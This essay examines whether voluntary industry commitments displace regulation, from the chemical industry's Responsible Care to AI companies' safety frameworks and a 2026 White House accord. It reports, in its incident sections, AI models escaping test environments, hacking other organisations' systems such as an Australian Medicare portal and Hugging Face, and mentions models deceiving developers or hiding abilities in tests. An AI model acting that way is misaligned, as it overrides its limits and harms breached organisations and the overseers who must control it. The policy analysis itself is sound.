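Sometimes there is no law to displace. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) offers a rival model in which a government gives companies publicity and modest technical help if they meet environmental goals. Governments may use these weak tools because political opposition has already ruled out a tax. Even a partly kept promise is then a gain, because the alternative is nothing.

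The two accounts are hard to tell apart from outside. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reports that the companies that made commitments to the US government in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The commitments could still have displaced such regulations if they made legislators feel less urgency. To judge whether they did, one would have to know how likely Congress was to act without them.

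### Voters, activists and officials

The model assumes that people who want a law will want it less once companies have promised something. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments to measure how three groups that demand environmental regulation (voters, activists and government officials) responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, the bird conservation society, helped them reach the activists. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

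The effect of full participation fits the model, because a promise that covers only half an industry delivers less. The effect of modest programmes is harder to explain. In the model, people accept less than the law would give them because campaigning takes money and effort. Survey participants didn't have to campaign, so under the model only a promise of the full 60 units should satisfy them. They may have considered the burden strict rules would place on society, or they may have given the companies credit for making an effort. If they were giving credit for effort, companies could displace laws with smaller promises than the model implies.

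The experiments are more relevant to policy because they included officials, who have a more direct part in making it. But the experiments recorded only attitudes. In a real dispute, campaigners would be telling the same people that the programme was too weak, and a legislator would also have to consider donors, party leaders and the next election.

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) write that few studies had asked whether private governance changes voters' preferences. They describe the work of Malhotra and colleagues, which covered six environmental issues, as a notable exception. They add that the benefits of replacing regulation with private governance depend on the initiative being genuine rather than "greenwashing".

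Research on public attitudes to AI is less directly relevant. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries on how people want AI to be regulated. The researchers randomly varied several features of a policy to see which ones changed people's support. On average, respondents preferred government authority to private authority and safety to innovation, whether the AI was for the workplace, policing or warfare.

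People who generally prefer government authority can still accept a company's promise on a particular issue. Malhotra and colleagues chose groups that already wanted environmental regulation, and modest voluntary programmes still weakened their demand for it.

A company's promise could reduce support for AI regulation by making people trust the company more, or by persuading them that AI is becoming safer even if they don't come to trust the company. In the seven-country study, people who considered AI a high risk were more likely to support regulation, but trust in technology companies had no significant association with support. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), another survey, the relationship between trust in industry and support for regulation depended on whether the analysis also accounted for how risky people thought AI was, which might be because people who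 trust companies also tend to see less danger. These findings are correlations. A direct test would show some participants a company's promise and compare their answers with those of participants who hadn't seen it.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a well-studied case of a promise made under public pressure. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the failings of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association, founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, created the programme and made it a condition of membership.

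King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members agreed to ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes set no pollution targets. Each company had to reduce its waste continually, but it chose how much and by what means, and it assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

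King and Lenox used the toxic emissions reports that American plants have to file with the federal government. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were also more likely to belong, and they had more to gain from the reputation that membership offered.

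In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, such as a habit of reporting emissions more fully, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. They are therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up.

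The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, and a member could still have truthfully told the public so. Only a comparison with non-members shows how little of this fall the programme can explain. In one analysis, the annual rate of improvement after 1990 rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Membership would then have protected companies from criticism, which is what a company would want from a promise meant to displace a law.

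Later research is divided. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using statistical methods designed to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list that study, along with King and Lenox's, as finding voluntary programmes counter-productive, but they also cite others that found such programmes quite effective. In 2005 Responsible Care began to require all participants to obtain independent certification, and *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examines accidents before and after that change.

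This evidence does not prove that Responsible Care displaced a law. Congress tightened the federal rules on toxic air pollution in 1990, a year after the programme began. The case is better evidence of what happens when a promise has no numerical target and no penalty for breaking it. In the model's terms, the public could not tell whether the industry had offered 40 units or 5.

King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. According to earlier research that they cite, the institute was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. If self-regulation works because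 of outside enforcement, then a promise that removes the prospect of a regulator also removes the main reason to keep that promise.

### A weak rule on the wrong company

Companies that can't prevent a law may still influence whom it binds. A developer trains a general-purpose AI model, and other companies, called deployers, adapt it for uses such as medical advice or customer service. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show that a weak safety rule for deployers can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. Such a rule can still seem sensible, because the danger depends on how the model is used.

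In the simplest version of their model, the developer first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the deployer then raises it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue equals the final level of safety. Suppose the two companies split it equally. Improving safety becomes more expensive the more a company does, so each company's cost is the square of its own contribution:

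developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (developer's contribution)²

deployer's profit = ½ × final safety − (deployer's contribution)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25 to the product's safety level, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The total is 0.5. If a law then bars the deployer from selling a product below 0.4, the developer can stop investing in safety altogether, because the deployer will have to make up the difference. Without the law, stopping would have cut the developer's profit to 0.125, because the deployer would have added only 0.25.

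| Rule | Developer contributes | Deployer contributes | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule on the deployer lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.4 and transfers profit to the developer. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some weak rule on the deployer will backfire whenever the two companies share revenue. A rule cannot backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the companies would have reached without it. In simulations of a fuller version, where companies also invest in performance, rules backfired when they set the standard slightly below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the deployer.

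In the example, regulating both companies works better, doubling safety and raising both companies' profits. The companies could not have reached this result by promising each other to invest more. Once the developer contributed 0.5, the deployer would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.5 it promised. The developer would expect this, so it would not contribute 0.5. A binding rule lets each company rely on the other to invest. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly call for regulation.

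The result depends on customers paying for safety. If an AI system helps a criminal defraud a stranger, the stranger isn't a customer, and the companies may lose little revenue. The model also assumes that a regulator can measure safety and punish every breach, so it can't predict how much a particular law would help. It does show how a developer could gain from a law that binds only its customers, even if the developer sincerely believes regulation should focus on uses.

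### Pressure from investors

In the displacement model, a company looks for the cheapest outcome. Some advocates of AI safety argue that investors leave OpenAI and Anthropic little choice but to do the same, even though OpenAI began as a non-profit and Anthropic's founders presented it as a company devoted to safety.

The argument starts with the cost of computing power. Only large technology companies and investors can provide the enormous sums needed to build the most capable models, and they expect a return. If a company held back a profitable model for reasons that went well beyond legal liability, its backers could fund a less cautious rival instead. The companies that remain at the frontier are therefore those that act as though they were maximising profit, whatever their founders wanted. Such a company will keep its voluntary safety policies only until they become expensive, and it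 will resist outside rules that reduce its profits. If it can't stop those rules, it will try to make them light, suited to its own methods or burdensome for competitors.

Supporters of the argument point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. Within days, Altman returned and most of the board left. But nearly all of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to leave, and many had a financial stake in the company. The episode is good evidence that an unusual corporate structure could not withstand commercial pressure. It is less clear that the pressure came mainly from investors, and the dispute was not about a law.

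Under this argument, profit and safety can still align. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't make dangerous mistakes, so investors have reason to fund much technical safety research. A serious accident could also damage the whole AI industry, as Bhopal damaged the chemical industry, so anyone investing in AI for the next decade should want to prevent one. These incentives weaken the claim that safety policies are worthless, but they give companies little reason to prevent harms that fall on other people and are hard to trace.

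Competition explains why a company would avoid bearing a cost alone. It doesn't explain opposition to a rule that binds every competitor equally, since investors can't escape it by moving their money to a rival. In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies even profit from rules on both developers and deployers. Defenders of the investor argument can reply that a common rule may still reduce the whole industry's profits, especially if it delays products or makes companies pay for harm to strangers. A company driven by profit may therefore support some laws and oppose others.

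The argument, as usually stated, is also hard to test. If opposing a bill counts as resistance and supporting one counts as shaping it, then every position a company takes confirms the theory. A fairer test would look for cases where concern for safety and pressure from investors lead to different behaviour. For example, a company might support strict duties on its own models, with outside inspection and penalties, when it could have had a rule that applied only to its customers. Investor pressure would be a poor explanation for that choice unless the duties hurt the company's rivals more.

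## Voluntary commitments in practice, from 2023 to the White House Accord of 2026

In the displacement model, a promise harms the public if people believe it and the company breaks it. Before 2026, the leading AI companies had made two rounds of joint promises, one to the White House and one at a summit in Seoul. Researchers have tried to measure how well the companies kept them.

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. They agreed to have experts test new models for dangerous abilities before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, and guard unreleased model weights against theft. They would encourage outsiders to report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what each model could and couldn't do. They would also study AI's risks to society and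 build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024).

Several of these commitments are so vague that they would be hard to break. A company that promises to share information about risks, with no deadline and no list of what it must share, can tell a government very little and still claim to have kept its promise.

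The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, including firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. In its framework, each company would define the point at which a model's risks became intolerable and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below it. If the safeguards couldn't keep risks below that point, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

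### How well companies kept them

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

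A zero here means that a company published nothing that earned a point. The company may still have guarded its weights well and withheld the details because they could help a thief. A company could also score well by fully describing a weak practice. The average score is therefore a poor estimate of the share of the promise that companies delivered, which is the quantity used in the displacement model. But the public has to judge a promise by what it can see, and most companies gave it no evidence about weight security. They could have published an outside expert's verdict without revealing how they protected their weights.

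The easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check is whether companies published safety frameworks, and twelve had done so by late 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI issued a draft in February 2025 and said a final version would follow within three months, but it took six. Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent.

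The companies had never promised to meet those 65 criteria, so low marks don't prove that anyone broke the Seoul commitments. But Stelling and colleagues found one gap that comes close to a breach, which is that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without that information, outsiders can't tell when a company has exceeded the limit it promised to respect.

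A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the difficulty. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 without a safety report, and published a first report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google, which had called the March release "experimental", maintained that it was honouring them. The parliamentarians could not take the question to a court or regulator, and the dispute went no further.

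### Rewriting the frameworks

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by revising it. The safety frameworks of Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework) have each gone through several versions, and most of the major revisions loosened one promise while tightening another.

| Revision | Looser | Tighter |
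|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt similar measures | Recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability; addresses models that deceive their developers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Drops persuasion from the tracked risks; allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Adds research on newer risks, such as models that hide their abilities in tests |
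| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protection of model weights no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | – | Adds harmful manipulation; extends safety reviews to large-scale use inside the company |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause training whenever safeguards fall behind | Regular published risk reports, with outside review in some cases |

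OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk five months before Google DeepMind began tracking manipulation. Either decision may be reasonable, since the risk is hard to measure. But each company set its own duties, and a company that finds a risk expensive to control has a reason to conclude that the risk is minor.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The timing invites suspicion because the company changed the standard just before applying it. But Anthropic also adopted the stricter safeguards before it had established that the model needed them, which its policy did not clearly require.

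The revision of February 2026 was the most consequential. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards failed to keep up with its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. Under the new version, it would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It also observed that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and that safety had gained little traction in federal policy.

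This resembles the displacement model's prediction that a company will promise less once the threat of a law recedes. Anthropic's own explanation was that it worried more about rivals than about legislators, but both accounts predict the same behaviour. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised to do less and disclose more, and it announced the change openly. A year earlier, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made parts of their own promises depend on what competitors did. Lenox's point about industry self-regulation applies here, since each company hesitates to take on a burden that others can escape.

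### A breach in June and a disclosure in September

For voluntary commitments to work, companies also have to report their own failures, which outsiders often can't see. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models had exceeded their intended limits.

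In one of OpenAI's cases, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government learned of the breach in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

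OpenAI may have known about the breach in June and waited to disclose it, or its monitoring may have missed the breach for weeks or months. These failures would need different remedies. The government depended on OpenAI to say which had happened, because the company held the records of what its agent had done. In either case, Australian officials lost about three months in which they could have closed the hole in the portal and checked for other intruders.

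It is harder to say that OpenAI broke a promise. In 2023 it had committed to share information about risks with governments, and in September it did. The commitment set no deadline, so OpenAI could have met it by sharing the information after three days or after three months.

These disclosures are also evidence in favour of self-reporting, since companies admitted to conduct that embarrassed them and exposed them to lawsuits. OpenAI already faces a class action over another incident, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. But the public learned from the press, not from a company disclosure, that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the models began hacking outside systems. The New York Times reported this on 29 September, drawing on company emails. A company may report an accident that its victims could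 discover anyway without disclosing the decisions that led to it.

### The accord of 29 September

The Times published its report on the day President Trump gathered the industry's leaders for lunch at the White House. That evening he posted a document with two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Trump signed the document with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of five other companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI, now part of SpaceX (Elon Musk). Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the lunch.

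The accord fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should then set up four layers of checks, which the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes almost in full:

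1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
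4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. A closing passage says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and the signatories commit to the steps whether or not that happens.

The document's operative verb is "should", which lawyers usually read as a recommendation, rather than the stronger "must" that the Free Press Journal used to describe it. The closing commitment partly makes up for this, because the signatories undertake to carry out the steps. The bigger weakness is that nobody can hold them to it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in what the White House announced. Trump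 named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims.

Ordinary law also gives the promises a little force. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and a company that tells investors its safeguards undergo independent audits can be sued if they don't. Such a suit would protect shareholders against a false statement, but it would not help the operator of a hacked portal.

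The third layer has a subtler weakness, which is that the auditor assesses whether controls operate "as intended" and the company defines what is intended. If a company designs its monitoring to review one in a thousand of its agents' actions, and the system does so, the auditor could truthfully report that the control works even though the remaining actions go unreviewed. The auditor would need an independent standard to criticise the design, but under the accord the companies write the standards too.

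Companies also don't have to publish what the auditors find. Reports go to a committee of directors, so the public may learn that an audit took place but not that it went badly. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assurance, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the audits or what makes an auditor independent. That leaves open who chooses and pays the auditors, a familiar problem in other industries.

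The accord is stronger than the 2023 promises on companies' internal governance, adding outside audits of their controls and a board committee. It is weaker on openness, because its four layers leave out the 2023 promises to publish models' capabilities and limits and to share information with governments. The layers also omit the central idea of the Seoul commitments, a level of risk at which a company stops developing or deploying a model.

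Trump told reporters that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories later agreed, in December, to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The deadline for hiring auditors makes that promise easier to test, because in January a journalist can ask each company for its auditor's name, which is a better question than whether its controls are "robust".

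### Senator Warner's bill

Earlier on the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have done much of this by law. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls.

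| | White House Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | The companies develop them in regular meetings | The AI Safety Board sets them |
| Outside examination | An auditor or evaluator, who works with the company | The board, with access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| Incidents | Internal teams and auditors report to a committee of directors | Developers report within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
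| Force | "Morally binding" | Enforceable by law |

The Medicare breach shows what the incident deadline might have changed. If the bill had been in force and the 30 days ran from the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by July. If they ran from when the company discovered the breach, the deadline would have depended on its monitoring, which is a reason to regulate monitoring as well as reporting. In either case, OpenAI would have had to report to American authorities, who would then have had to decide whether to tell Australia.

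Warner asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He argued that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily while the United States was racing China. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

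### Did the accord displace the bill?

The order of events doesn't support the simplest version of the argument that the accord displaced regulation. Cruz blocked Warner's bill in the Senate on the same day that the industry promised to police itself, but he objected before Trump had posted the accord, and his reported reasons did not include it. He could have known roughly what was coming, since plans for the lunch had been public for two weeks. But Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and senators often request unanimous consent to put their opponents on record, with little hope of passing anything, because a single objection defeats the request.

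The president and the congressional leaders had also made their opposition clear before the accord. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that by 15 September Trump had called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." Thune wasn't sure that his own bill with Klobuchar would get "any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote. Several bipartisan bills were in circulation, but none had enough support to advance.

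A law was so unlikely to pass in September that the accord had very little to displace. The companies' behaviour is therefore puzzling under the model, which predicts that companies offer nothing when the threat is low. One explanation is that they offered something that took little effort. OpenAI's board, for example, had had a safety committee since 2024. Another is that they were looking further ahead. Public opinion was turning against the industry, elections were weeks away, and Senator Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor of Warner's bill, wanted Congress to take up the subject after the elections. The companies may also have wanted to reassure investors and customers. Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking very large sums, and Huang told the reporters at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned".

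A third explanation is that the government itself used the pact in place of regulation. In the displacement model, companies volunteer a promise to head off officials who might otherwise regulate, but here the officials asked for the promise. Johnson had said on 15 September that he and Trump "are summoning" the AI leaders to the White House, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump "extracted" the pact from them. The administration had already ruled out a law and needed some answer to the summer's hacking incidents. This fits the displacement model less well than it fits Lyon's account, in which governments turn to voluntary agreements once politics has ruled out stronger tools, though here much of the political opposition came from the government itself.

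The best evidence for a link is what politicians said afterwards. Speaking outside the White House, Johnson did not commit to any legislation and pointed instead to the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu reads as treating the matter as closed. Duball calls the accord a stopgap in place of legislation. Opponents of regulation had been saying for weeks that companies could regulate themselves, and now they had a signed document to cite. In the terms used for Yew and Judge's argument, this supports a claim about function but only weakly supports a claim about outcome, because Johnson had reached the same conclusion two weeks earlier without the document. He also gave other reasons for inaction, including that advances in the technology had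 made an earlier House report on AI policy out of date.

Some of the people involved saw the accord as a step towards law. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who had rejected Trump's "hoax" label, wanted the industry to work out its own rules so that Congress could "codify some of them". Zuckerberg and Amodei each called the accord "a start", and Amodei added that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The accord did not satisfy Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, who argued in the Washington Post the same day for mandatory testing before release.

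The accord could still displace legislation later. A senator who had been ready to vote for a bill might wait to see how the audits go, and each new deadline in the accord gives another reason to wait. Such a delay would be much better evidence of displacement than anything said on 29 September, because most of the people who praised self-regulation that day had never wanted government regulation.

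### The reception

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank generally wary of regulation, gave the accord a qualified welcome. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation but adds that it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. There is a reasonable case for this view. Six competitors agreed on a common structure within weeks of the worst incidents, while Congress could not agree on a bill. If legislators later decide to require audits, companies and auditors will already have some practice. The accord also asked for outside assessment from the beginning, whereas the chemical industry's Responsible Care program added outside certification 16 years after it began.

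Critics reply that outside assessment can't change a company's incentives. Schatz asked the Senate whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would restrain themselves at the expense of their share price. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition that drives developers to make unsafe decisions. Pascal says the public bears the consequences of those decisions, so a company can follow all four layers and still take risks that are worthwhile to it only because other people would suffer most of the harm. Unlike an internal audit, liability would make the company take that harm into account.

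Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, had made a related argument at the Brookings Institution a few days before the lunch. His concern in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) is that AI companies' decisions should serve the public interest. The accord illustrates the problem because its chain of responsibility ends with a committee of each company's own directors. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors have to balance the public's interest against the shareholders', but members of the public have almost no legal means of enforcing that duty.

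These objections do not depend on anyone being dishonest. Directors who read every report and auditors who write accurate ones would still be judging whether a company has met its own aims. People outside the company should judge whether those aims are strict enough, but the accord gives them no say except through the companies' standards meetings, if the companies invite them.

The Paris Call, which came six weeks later, nominally gives governments a larger role. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes safe AI as a "common responsibility". The version on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, while the White House Accord starts from each company's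 responsibility for its own technology. The Paris signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents, a commitment which is not in the accord and which could have helped Australia in June. They promised less on outside testing than the accord's signatories did, allowing it only "where appropriate". They also set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed both documents, Google and Meta signed only the accord, and the US government did not sign the Paris Call.

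## The immaturity of safety testing as a reason to delay rules

The White House Accord leaves the companies to develop standards for their own models. Defenders of such arrangements often argue that nobody yet knows how to test an advanced model well enough to put the test into law. Yew and Judge see this defence as half of a loop, in which better tests give companies' promises more authority while unfinished research gives legislators a reason to wait.

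In their safety frameworks, companies describe their evaluations as rigorous. Anthropic writes of "strong evidence" about a model's skills, and OpenAI of evaluations with "high precision and high recall", meaning that most models they flag have the dangerous ability and they miss few that do. When the same companies advise governments, they describe the science of evaluation as "nascent" and recommend research and flexibility over detailed legal duties.

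A safety test can be the best available and still be poor, so both descriptions can be true. The accusation therefore depends on how companies have used the word "nascent". Yew and Judge rely mainly on three company documents, each of which gives a different impression when read in full.

### OpenAI's two comments

In March 2024, OpenAI told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, that "the science of AI risk evaluations is nascent" (OpenAI, 2024). It was replying to questions about models whose weights anyone can download. Yew and Judge quote this comment but misdate it to 2023.

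OpenAI's actual submission, *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), gives much less support to the claim that AI companies use the immaturity of safety testing to delay rules. OpenAI supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. To keep its licence, a developer might have to assess risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards. OpenAI admitted that nobody had settled how to choose outside assessors or what they should measure, but it did not treat this as a reason to give up on licensing.

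OpenAI's March 2024 comment no longer mentioned licensing. OpenAI wrote that developers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model should check it for catastrophic risks, but it did not ask for a law requiring this. It strongly supported the "voluntary innovation-friendly and science-first approach" of the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI was answering different questions in the two comments, so the omission may not be a reversal. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees a wider change of position. It points out that Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision.

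The 2024 comment also contains better evidence for the loop than the sentence Yew and Judge quote. OpenAI cited its own study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat, which found "no significant marginal risk", meaning little danger beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. It added that "the science indicates" relatively low risk from cheaper models, but a few paragraphs later it called this science nascent. If the tests are too immature to support a law, they can't offer much reassurance either. OpenAI did concede that the evidence could neither rule out catastrophic risks nor show that they were imminent.

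Others who answered the agency in June 2023 started from the same premise but reached different conclusions. Anthropic wrote in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) that there was "no robust and comprehensive process" for evaluating advanced systems, and offered to help build an auditing framework that government agencies could use. A working group of scholars urged the government to move quickly even though mechanisms for accountability were "relatively nascent" (AIPGWG's *Recommendations to NTIA on Policy for AI Accountability*, 2023).

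### Amodei's letter on SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature was debating SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. In a letter to Newsom signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain.

Yew and Judge quote from the letter's list of those benefits. Amodei called AI safety "a nascent field" and wrote that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". But he immediately went on to argue that a young science also gives the state a reason to push companies to invest in it, as the bill would. Yew and Judge quote part of this second argument too, but present the whole passage as a case for lighter regulation.

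Another passage of the letter supports the argument better. Anthropic had earlier objected to a proposed state body that would have issued detailed guidance, backed by enforcement before any harm occurred. Amodei called this "too rigid, given the nascent state of AI technology". By the time he wrote, legislators had removed the body from the bill, moved some of its powers elsewhere and greatly narrowed enforcement before harm. Anthropic had therefore used the field's immaturity to argue against a binding rule, and the legislature had weakened that rule. But the bill had many other critics, and the letter doesn't show whose objections influenced the legislature.

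The law Amodei wanted would require companies to be open about their safety practices, because the public could not check whether companies followed them. It would add stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes, since otherwise a company could adopt very weak practices and risk only public disapproval. It would avoid burdens that did nothing to prevent catastrophes. Amodei thought detailed rules might become appropriate "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years".

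Amodei expected serious misuse of AI to become possible in perhaps one to three years, so on his own estimates the danger could arrive before the detailed rules did. The timetable for those rules allows outsiders to hold the company to its argument. Two years had passed by August 2026, and anyone who still thinks testing is too immature for detailed rules should be able to say what is missing.

The day after Amodei's letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called SB 1047's requirements "premature" and asked for a veto in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). The AI Now Institute places Anthropic closer to the bill's opponents than Amodei's letter alone would suggest, because the company first opposed the bill and then gave it only hedged support.

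### What Anthropic's framework left unchanged

The third document is Anthropic's September 2023 announcement of its safety framework. Anthropic assured customers that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products". Yew and Judge take this as a sign that such frameworks may do little to change what companies already do.

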